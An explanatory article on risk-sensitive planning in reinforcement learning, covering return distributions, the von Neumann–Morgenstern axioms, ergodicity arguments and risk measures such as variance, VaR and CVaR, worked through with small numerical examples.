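# Risk-sensitive planning with return distributions: managing rare catastrophic outcomes

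## What is a return distribution, and what does its average hide?

Risk-sensitive planning is the study of how an agent should choose actions when it cares about the whole spread of possible results, not just the average. An agent here is anything that makes a series of decisions in surroundings it does not fully control, such as a robot, a trading program or the controller of a chemical plant. Most methods for building agents rank actions by their average outcome. That ranking becomes contentious when an action nearly always goes well but very occasionally goes disastrously wrong, because the average combines the usual result and the disastrous one into a single number.

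### States, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. For every state and action, the MDP specifies the probability of each combination of next state and reward. Working out what to do when these probabilities are known is called planning, while learning how to act well from trial runs is called reinforcement learning.

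"Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The state must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

The same chapter describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on low charge it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. A search on low charge may drain the battery, and then someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, for a reward of −3. Suppose that a completed search always brings in two cans, that a search on low charge drains the battery with probability 0.1, and that a search on high charge leaves the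 charge high or low with equal probability.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. "Always search" is a policy for the can-collecting robot, and "search on high charge, recharge on low" is another. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the total reward it collects from some point onward. The total is usually discounted:

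$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10.

Because chance affects every step, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. These returns are usually summarised by their expected value, found by multiplying each possible return by its probability and adding up the results. Richard Bellman wrote in 1957 that it was "fairly unanimously accepted" to measure a policy by "some average of the possible outcomes", a passage that Bellemare (2023) uses as a starting point for criticism in the lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The textbook chapter goes further than Bellman and states a "reward hypothesis", that everything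 people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards. An agent that ranks its choices by expected return alone is risk-neutral.

Expected returns are convenient because the agent can calculate them one step at a time. Write $v_\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. Bellman's equation is then

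$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

The value of a state is the average, over everything that may happen in the next step, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The calculation needs only one number per state to account for later rewards, so it doesn't have to list whole futures.

For the robot that always searches, with a discount factor of 0.9, the equation gives a value of about 16.48 on high charge and 15.70 on low charge. The low-charge value is 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 15.70) for the searches that succeed, plus 0.1 × (−3 + 0.9 × 16.48) for those that end in a rescue. The sum includes the rescue, but the agent cannot recover the chance of a rescue or its penalty from the total of 15.70 alone.

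### The distribution behind the average

Suppose the robot starts on low charge, searches exactly twice, and does not discount. With probability 0.81, both searches succeed and the return is 4. With probability 0.19, one search succeeds and the other ends in a rescue, for a return of −1. Both searches cannot fail, because if the first drains the battery, the robot makes the second on a full charge, which always succeeds. The expected return is 0.81 × 4 + 0.19 × (−1) = 3.05, although the only possible returns are 4 and −1.

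The returns 4 and −1, with probabilities 0.81 and 0.19, form a return distribution. In general, a return distribution gives the probabilities of all the returns that may follow when the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows a given policy. Its mean is the ordinary expected value. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, called it the value distribution. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argued for "return distribution function" as more correct, because the object assigns a distribution of returns to each state-action pair. The later name avoids confusion with "value", which in this field normally means the average.

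A return is random because the immediate reward, the next state, and the return from that next state can all vary. The return distribution describes this randomness in the world. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it does not measure the agent's uncertainty about the world. If the robot's designers don't know whether a search drains the battery one time in ten or one time in five, they face epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true probabilities. A return distribution calculated with the figure of one in ten does not reflect that uncertainty.

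There are two standard ways to write a distribution down. The cumulative distribution function gives, for any number $y$, the probability that the return $Z$ is $y$ or less:

$$F(y) = \Pr(Z \le y)$$

For the two searches, $F(y)$ is 0 when $y$ is below −1, 0.19 from −1 up to but not including 4, and 1 from 4 onward. The quantile at probability $u$ is the smallest return $y$ for which $F(y)$ is at least $u$. The robot's 0.1 quantile is therefore −1, because $F$ rises from 0 to 0.19 there, and its 0.5 quantile, the median, is 4.

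### A rare disaster and a coin toss

In a simple example of a rare disaster, a safe action always returns 5, while a risky action returns 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 with probability 0.001. The risky action's mean return is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99. The table compares these two actions with a third, which returns 10 or 0 with equal probability.

| Action | Possible returns | Mean | 0.05 quantile | 0.001 quantile |
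|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky | 10 (probability 0.999) or −1000 (probability 0.001) | 8.99 | 10 | −1000 |
| Even odds | 10 or 0 (probability 0.5 each) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A risk-neutral agent compares 8.99 with 5 and takes the risky action. The possible disaster lowers the mean from 10 to 8.99, but the agent keeps no record that −1000 was possible. It would store the same number for a guaranteed return of 8.99, or for a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.899 and 0 otherwise. If its owner later wants to know how likely a loss is, or how large it could be, they cannot find out from the stored averages. Whether the agent was wrong to take the risky action depends on whether −1000 already expresses how bad the disaster is.

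The 0.05 quantile also misses the disaster, which occupies only the worst thousandth of outcomes. For the risky action, this quantile is 10, higher than both the safe payment and the mean. An agent that kept only the mean and the 0.05 quantile would rate the risky action higher on both. To show the loss, a summary would have to reach into that worst thousandth.

The third row of the table comes from *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with the certain payment of 5. The two actions have the same mean, so an agent that knows only means must choose between them arbitrarily, even though one pays nothing half the time. The paper uses this pair to show a limit of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state and stores statistics about them in a tree. The usual versions of this method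 keep only an estimated mean for each action, so running more simulations cannot separate two actions whose true means are equal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the same problem for whole policies, with two that have identical expected returns but visibly different distributions.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls the mean "just one choice of statistical functional", meaning one of many ways to turn a distribution into a number. An agent can calculate the mean from the distribution but cannot do the reverse.

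### Representing, preferring, learning

Three claims about return distributions are easily confused: that an agent should represent them, that it should prefer the less risky ones, and that representing them helps it learn better. Each needs its own argument, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

An agent can learn the full distribution of returns and still ignore risk when it acts. C51, the agent that made return distributions popular, is an example. Bellemare and colleagues trained this neural network to play Atari video games. For each available action, it learns a probability for each of 51 possible returns. In the game *Space Invaders*, they examined a moment when three of the actions released the player's laser too early and eventually lost the game. The learned distributions for those actions put substantial probability on a return of 0, and the distributions for the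 safe actions did not. But apart from occasional random moves for exploration, C51 chose the action whose distribution had the highest mean. Its designers left choosing on the basis of the full distribution to future work. An agent built this way would take the risky action above even if it had learned the one-in-a-thousand chance of −1000 exactly, because that action's mean return of 8.99 is higher than the alternative's 5.

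To prefer the less risky option, an agent needs a risk measure as well as a return distribution. A risk measure is a rule that turns the distribution into the number the agent maximises. One example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return within some worst fraction of outcomes. Trinh and colleagues build their planner on CVaR and note that when this fraction is set to 1, which includes every outcome, the planner maximises expected return. The stored distributions can be the same whether the planner uses the worst outcomes or all of them. Identical distributions can even support opposite choices. Bellemare cites a 1980 experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam on foraging birds, in which well-fed birds preferred a guaranteed amount of food to a fifty-fifty gamble and hungry birds preferred the gamble.

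Evidence that learning return distributions improves an agent's performance comes from 57 Atari games. Bellemare and colleagues compared C51, which learns distributions, with DQN, the earlier network it was based on, which learns only one expected return per action. They reported a median score of 178% of a human baseline for C51 and 79% for DQN, and C51 did better in 50 of the games. Both agents aim for the highest expected return, so the difference was not due to caution. The result surprised the researchers, who suggested that learning distributions matters when the agent has to approximate, as it must when a game has too many states to store individually. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the gain to a richer set of training signals, since the network predicts many probabilities instead of one number.

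In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) tested that suggestion by giving exactly the same experience to two learners, one that learned expected returns and one that learned distributions. They proved that when the learners keep a separate entry for each state and action, the standard distributional updates produce the same means as the ordinary ones at every step, so an agent that acts on means makes the same choices with either. The same holds for simple linear approximation with a suitable form of update. On a 12-by-12 grid, one distributional learner performed identically to its ordinary counterpart when both started from the same random seed. On a pole-balancing task with linear approximation, the distributional learners were slower than the ordinary one and did worse with a small set of features. The distributional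 learner C51 generally outperformed the ordinary one only with a two-layer neural network, and there both eventually reached the same level.

The learning advantage therefore seems specific to training neural networks. Lyle and colleagues' result implies that tracking distributions will not raise the average return of a planner that knows its MDP and can store an entry for every state. Such a planner has reason to track them only if it, or whoever relies on it, will use the information that the average leaves out.

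## If the reward already counts the disaster, why is the average not enough?

A defender of the average can accept that the risky action may end in a return of −1000 and still recommend it. The designer chose −1000 to express how bad the disaster is, and the mean of 8.99 already includes that value, weighted by its probability. On this view, an agent that chooses a certain return of 5 over the risky action counts the disaster twice.

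A theorem supports this objection. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks their options by average utility, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is.

### The theorem behind the average

The four conditions, or axioms, concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the axioms come to this, for any lotteries A, B and C:

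- **Completeness:** the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some probability $p$ makes B exactly as good as a gamble that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B if and only if, for every $p$ above 0, a gamble that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.

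An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The case for using the average depends mostly on the independence axiom. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* with two coins that have the same bias. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires someone who prefers apples to bananas to prefer the first coin, whatever the bias. The choice of coin only matters on heads, when the apple is better. The chocolate never comes with the fruit, so it can't make the fruit better or worse.

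Continuity gives the figure of −1000 a definite meaning. On a scale where the good result has a utility of 10 and the safe result 5, a disaster has a utility of −1000 if the designer is indifferent between the safe action and a gamble that ends in disaster with probability 5/1010, or about one in 202, and otherwise gives the good result. The risky action's chance of disaster is only about a fifth of that. A designer who still refuses it, and whose preferences meet the axioms, has assigned the disaster the wrong utility. If they would be indifferent at a probability of one in a thousand, the right utility is −4990.

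Some people would deny that a disaster such as a death has any break-even point. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode a goal without one, because it makes every outcome comparable with every other at some finite rate of exchange. But an agent that puts avoiding deaths ahead of everything else must accept any other loss, however large, for even a tiny reduction in the chance of a death.

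### Rewards as rough scores

The theorem justifies averaging utility, but the rewards in a working system are usually rough, hand-written scores. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Its designer must decide how many minutes of delay are worth a slightly lower chance of a crash, and few people have a considered answer. The same paper includes an algorithm for deriving rewards from preferences. It sorts outcomes by preference, then searches for the probability at which each one is as good as a gamble between the best and the worst. Using it requires someone to answer all these preference questions consistently, including those about gambles that could end in a crash.

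A score can also be wrong because it stops counting too early. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot on an average of one trip in a hundred. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

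Baumann and colleagues use the robot example to warn against relying on averages. The average favors the wrong route here only because it covers a single trip. Over $n$ trips, if a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the direct route through the crowd has an expected total of $8910\,(1 - 0.99^n)$ and the safe route has $80n$. The safe route has the higher expected total once $n$ reaches 23, so a risk-neutral agent that plans for at least that many trips and must use the same route every time will choose the safe one.

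Making the agent cautious about its per-trip score is a less reliable fix. Under CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, the safe route scores higher over the worst 5% of trips, with 80 points against 72 for the direct route. Over the worst 20%, the direct route scores higher, with 85.5. The choice should depend on how many deliveries the robot has left, but neither figure does. Rewards are rough, so a designer has good reason to distrust a mean of 8.99, but the first step should be to improve the reward.

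### When the value of the total is curved

Even a designer with fully thought-out preferences may be unable to write them as rewards. The expected utility theorem assigns a utility to each complete outcome, which in planning is a trajectory, the whole history of states and actions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the theorem to preferences over lotteries on a finite set of trajectories. A Markov decision process is more restrictive because it scores a trajectory by adding up a separate reward for each step.

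Suppose an agent must collect at least 10 to pay a debt, and any smaller total is useless. It first receives 0 or 5 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If it already has 5, it should take the certain 5, which guarantees that it can pay. If it has 0, it should gamble, because only the gamble can bring it to 10. This plan pays the debt with probability 0.75. An agent whose state leaves out what it has collected must choose the same way in both cases, so it pays the debt with probability of only 0.5.

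These preferences satisfy all four axioms, with a utility of 1 for paying the debt and 0 for failing. They conflict with the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what that claim needs. A per-step reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which doesn't depend on the futures. The utility of a history $h$ with step $t$ in front of it is then

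$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which is the familiar pattern of reward plus discounted future, except that the discount may vary with the step. The debt breaks this rule. With nothing in hand, the agent prefers the gamble to the certain 5. After a step that earns 5, it prefers the certain 5, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reached a closely related result, that a plain sum of rewards suffices only when the preferences meet an additivity axiom on top of the original four.

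Adding the total so far to the agent's state fixes the problem. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this extra quantity stock. The designer can then set each step's reward to the change in the utility of the total. The indebted agent receives 1 when its total reaches 10, and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral planner given this reward and state finds the plan that succeeds three times in four. An agent with a curved utility therefore needs a larger state, but then maximizing the mean total of the new rewards is enough.

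Storing return distributions does not remove the need for the larger state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* identifies which objectives an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards one step at a time, with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Even if the agent carries the entire return distribution back from step to step, the objective must have two properties. The first is essentially the independence axiom. The second, the translation property, requires that adding the same amount to every return never reverses a preference, and the debt fails it. Among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution, only the mean and the exponential utilities, which average an exponential function of the return, have both properties.

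### When the weight of the disaster may change

A designer who is unsure only about how bad the disaster is can account for that uncertainty in the average. If −1000 and −10,000 seem equally plausible, the agent can plan with their mean, −5500. The risky action is then worth 9.99 − 5.5 = 4.49, so the agent chooses the safe action.

Storing the return distribution is useful when the designer later revises the reward for an outcome. Suppose the agent has stored the risky action's distribution, and the designer then concludes that the disaster should count as −6000. The mean recalculated from the distribution is 9.99 − 6 = 3.99, so the agent should switch away from the risky action. If the agent had stored only the original mean of 8.99, it would have to go back to its model of the world or collect new experience to make the correction.

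This advantage has limits. In a long task, a total of −1000 might come from one catastrophe or from a hundred small losses, and a distribution of totals doesn't separate them. If the owner only wants to change the weight on disasters, it would take less memory to store two averages for each action, the expected number of disasters and the expected reward from everything else, and combine them under any weight. The full distribution is useful when the owner may want to change the shape of the utility function or find how likely the total is to fall below some level. A recalculation also covers only the policies that the agent has already evaluated, which may not include the best one under the new weight.

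### Bets that multiply

Another reply concerns repeated gambles. Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann introduced the standard example in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). A player starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a toss.

After two tosses, the player has 225, 90, 90 or 36, all equally likely. The mean is 110.25, but the player has only a one-in-four chance of being ahead. On a typical path, heads and tails come up equally often, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, the median is about 0.52, while a few enormous but very unlikely fortunes raise the mean to about 13,150.

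In the version of the betting game that Baumann and colleagues discuss, the player chooses what fraction of their wealth to stake. Expected wealth is highest when they stake everything, but ten simulated players who did so all ended up with almost nothing. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also lost money. Baumann and colleagues attribute these losses to a lack of ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average over many parallel runs equals the average along one long run, and in this game the two move in opposite directions.

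Economists' shorter answer is that money is not utility. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer points out that someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would refuse these bets. The blog post *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* shows that one toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × ln 150 + 0.5 × ln 60 = 4.55, while keeping the 100 has a utility of 4.61. A player who can choose the stake maximizes expected log wealth by betting a quarter of their wealth each time, which gives growth of about 0.6% a toss.

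Peters and Gell-Mann recommend the same calculation for a different reason. When one player's wealth is repeatedly multiplied by random factors, its growth rate converges, with probability one, to the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. They argue that this justifies maximising growth without any appeal to psychology. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory compares probability distributions, even for a one-off decision, and needs no assumption about averages over time.

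Doctor and colleagues also show that the average growth rate can be a poor guide when disasters are rare. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1000 every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 every round, except that with probability 0.0001 it multiplies it by $10^{-200{,}000}$. B ends at $10 million with a probability above 0.999, yet A has the higher average growth rate because the rare disaster dominates B's average logarithm. An agent with logarithmic utility would also choose A, so the fact that an agent's rewards multiply is not enough reason to give it logarithmic utility.

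The coin toss is another case where the planner sums the wrong quantity. If the reward is the logarithm of each factor, the rewards add up correctly, their mean is about −0.053 per toss, and a risk-neutral agent declines to play.

### Preferences that break independence

Under all these replies, the agent still maximises expected utility, but with better rewards, a larger state or a more flexible record. An agent that maximises CVaR departs from expected utility, because its choices can violate independence whatever utilities the designer assigns. The table shows an example at a risk level of 0.5, where only the worst half of outcomes counts.

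| Choice | Possible returns | Mean | CVaR at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain payment | 4 for certain | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 0 or 10 (probability 0.5 each) | 5 | 0 |
| Certain payment, mixed with a half chance of 10 | 4 or 10 (probability 0.5 each) | 7 | 4 |
| Gamble, mixed with a half chance of 10 | 0 (probability 0.25) or 10 (probability 0.75) | 7.5 | 5 |

The agent scores the certain payment at 4 and the gamble at 0, so it prefers the payment. When each is mixed with the same half chance of 10, the scores become 4 and 5, and the preference reverses. This happens because zeros fill the whole worst half of the original gamble but only half of the worst half of the mixture, where tens make up the rest. The weight given to an outcome therefore depends on what else might have happened, which violates independence.

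A common safety rule has the same feature. Suppose an agent maximises its mean return but must keep the chance of disaster at or below one in 2000. It must reject the risky action, which has a one in 1000 chance of disaster, and take the safe 5. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the outcome of its chosen action or a certain 5. The risky choice now has a one in 2000 chance of disaster, which meets the limit, and a mean of 6.995, so the agent prefers it. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

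Many people have preferences like these. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function fits both choices. If $u(x)$ is the utility of $x$ million dollars, the first choice requires $0.1\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$ to exceed $0.11\,u(1)$, and the second requires the opposite.

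The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such people need not be irrational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has three ingredients, which she lists in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) as utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk. For outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ ordered from worst to best,

$$\text{REU} = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\bigl[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\bigr]$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of doing at least as well as $x_i$. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting that improvement. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r$ curves upward, as $p^2$ does, improvements that come only in the luckier cases count for less. With $r(p) = p^2$ and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the formula reproduces both of Allais's choices.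 CVaR fits it too, with the return itself as the utility and an $r$ that stays at 0 until $p$ reaches 1 − alpha and then rises in a straight line to 1.

Buchak's case rests partly on the claim that people can be cautious for two reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of none or two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. Expected utility theory has to give both the same curved utility function. Curvature is also a poor model of mild caution, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved. If an expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1000 or gaining any sum, however large.

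Accepting Buchak's theory doesn't settle the choice between 5 and 8.99. With rewards as utilities, the risky action is worth $-1000 + 1010\,r(0.999)$. If $r(p) = p^2$, that is 7.98, and the agent still takes the risk. It prefers the safe action only if $r$ is about as steep as $p^5$, which lowers the risky action's value to 4.96.

Critics argue that agents that violate independence will make plans they later abandon. Suppose an agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, chooses between the certain payment of 4 and the gamble from the table. Before the toss, an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5 plans to gamble on tails, because that plan scores 5 and the alternative scores 4. If the coin lands tails, however, the certain payment scores 4 and the gamble scores 0, so the agent abandons its plan. An agent that foresees this would give up almost a full point of reward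 to choose without knowing the result of the toss, because committing beforehand is worth 5 and choosing afterwards is worth only 4. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to give up reward to avoid information in this way.

Some philosophers keep expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million becomes "nothing, and regret", which has a lower utility than winning nothing otherwise would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that, with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, the axioms would no longer rule anything out.

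The designer of an artificial agent can also avoid this problem by fixing the whole policy before the first step, so that the agent can't reconsider. An agent committed to gambling on tails then gets the 5 it planned for, and information can't hurt it because it won't act on it. But on tails it must gamble even when it could take a certain 4, and its own risk measure, applied at that moment, would score the gamble at 0.

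## Which measure of risk should the agent use?

A designer who still wants the agent to refuse the risky action despite these objections must choose a risk measure. The choice matters because, at commonly used settings, the measures below score the risky action anywhere from −1000 to 10, which is above its mean. A guaranteed payment of 5 scores 5 under all of them except variance, so most of the comparisons depend on whether the risky action scores above or below 5.

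Many of these measures come from finance, where authors usually work with losses and quote levels such as 95%. The formulas here use rewards, and the level α is the fraction of outcomes in the worst tail, so a 95% level in finance corresponds to α = 0.05.

### Variance and value at risk

The variance of a return is its average squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])^2\bigr]$$

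The safe action has a variance of 0. The risky action's variance is 0.999 × 1.01² + 0.001 × 1008.99², or about 1019, and nearly all of that comes from the disaster. An agent that minimised variance alone would ignore each action's mean return, so designers usually subtract some multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.004, the risky action scores 8.99 − 4.08 = 4.91, so the agent chooses the safe action, which scores 5.

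Variance counts returns above the mean as heavily as returns below it. An action that returns 7.98 with probability 0.999 and 1017.98 with probability 0.001 has the same mean and variance as the risky action, so it also scores 4.91. The agent would choose a certain return of 5 over this action, even though the action never returns less than 7.98.

For some problems this flaw does no harm. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) considers investors who want the least risk for a required average return. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the required average is a binding limit, the investors choose the same portfolio whether they minimise variance or either of the tail measures described next, because mean and variance completely determine a normal distribution. Returns that include a one-in-a-thousand disaster are far from normal,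 so this result does not apply to them.

Value at risk (VaR) is another name for the quantile at probability α, the return at the edge of the worst α fraction of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{y : F(y) \ge \alpha\}$$

The risky action's 0.05 quantile is 10, so an agent that maximises VaR at that level takes the risk, and it would do the same if the disaster meant a loss of a million. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR is an odd measure because it gives the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases.

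VaR is easy to understand, as in "at least 95% of runs will return 10 or more." It also requires no estimate of how bad the disaster would be, which helps when nobody can make one. But it leaves out the part of the distribution that matters to a designer worried about a rare catastrophe.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks call expected shortfall, averages the returns within the worst α fraction. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile at probability $u$, then

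$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The worst 5% of the risky action's outcomes consists of the disaster, with probability 0.001, and ordinary results of 10, with probability 0.049, so the average is (−1 + 0.49)/0.05 = −10.2. For the worst 25%, the average is (−1 + 2.49)/0.25 = 5.96. In general, the average over the worst fraction α is 10 − 1.01/α for any α of at least 0.001, which falls below 5 when α is under 0.202. The agent therefore takes the risk if it averages the worst quarter of outcomes but refuses it if it averages the worst fifth.

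Many texts define CVaR as the average return given that the return is no better than VaR, which works when returns vary continuously but fails here. The risky action's VaR is 10 and every outcome is 10 or lower, so this definition averages all the outcomes and gives the overall mean of 8.99. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several such definitions and identifies one that behaves properly for any distribution. It subtracts the contribution of the surplus probability at VaR. In the example, the surplus beyond the worst 5% is 0.95, all at a return of 10, so CVaR is (8.99 − 0.95 × 10)/0.05 = −10.2, as before. Any code that computes CVaR from a planner's simulated returns needs this version, because those returns are always a finite list.

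CVaR gives equal weight to everything inside the worst fraction and none to anything outside it. Spectral risk measures relax this. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, define them by

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

where the weight $\phi(u)$ never increases as outcomes improve and has a total of 1. CVaR is the case in which $\phi$ equals 1/α up to α and 0 afterwards. Every spectral measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The simplest useful one mixes the mean, which is CVaR at level 1, with CVaR at a small level. An equal mix of the mean and CVaR at 0.05 scores the risky action at (8.99 − 10.2)/2, or about −0.61. Moghimi and Ku favour the family because a designer can describe many attitudes to risk with it, and they trained agents on several.

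Distortion risk measures are broader still. They use Buchak's formula, with the return itself as the utility, and let the weighting function $r$ be any function that rises from 0 to 1. The measure is spectral if $r$ curves upward. An $r$ that curves downward gives extra weight to the best outcomes, which makes the agent seek risk. VaR is also a distortion measure, with an $r$ that jumps from 0 to 1 at $p = 1 - \alpha$.

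### Two other ways to write CVaR

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise, because the agent must know where the worst fraction ends before it can average anything. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this. Write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In rewards, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{z}\Bigl\{\,z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z - Z)_+\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

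Here $z$ is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which returns fall short of it. If $z$ rises by a tiny amount, the first term rises by the same amount. The shortfall also grows by that amount in every outcome below $z$, so the second term subtracts an extra $F(z)/\alpha$ times that amount. Raising $z$ therefore increases the total as long as $F(z)$ is below $\alpha$, so the maximum is at VaR. At that threshold, the formula subtracts from VaR the average gap between VaR and the returns in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, which leaves the average return in that fraction.

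For the risky action at a level of 0.05, the expression in braces equals 0.98$z$ − 20 for thresholds between −1000 and 10. It rises to −10.2 at $z = 10$, then falls by 19 for each further unit of $z$.

This form helps because the quantity inside the braces is an ordinary average for any fixed $z$. Rockafellar and Uryasev could therefore search for the best portfolio and the best threshold together, which also gives the VaR. If sampled scenarios approximate the distribution, each one adds a term made of two straight pieces, and the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly even with many variables. Their derivation assumed a distribution without jumps, but a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete outcomes like those of the risky action.

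The other form involves an imaginary opponent who may change the probabilities. Suppose the possible returns are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The opponent picks new probabilities $\xi_i$ to make the agent's average as low as possible, but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\sum_i \xi_i x_i \quad \text{where}\quad 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}\ \text{ and }\ \sum_i \xi_i = 1$$

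The opponent starts with the worst return, raises its probability to the limit, and moves on to the next worst. The new probabilities total 1 once the opponent has covered the worst α fraction, since α × 1/α = 1. All better returns get a probability of 0, so the average under the new probabilities is CVaR. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives the threshold and reweighting forms side by side.

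A short calculation connects them. For any threshold $z$ and any permitted $\xi$,

$$\sum_i \xi_i x_i \;=\; z - \sum_i \xi_i (z - x_i) \;\ge\; z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,(z - x_i)_+$$

because the opponent can do no worse to the agent than put the maximum weight on every return below $z$. The lowest value of the left side therefore cannot be less than the highest value of the right side, and the two meet when $z$ is VaR.

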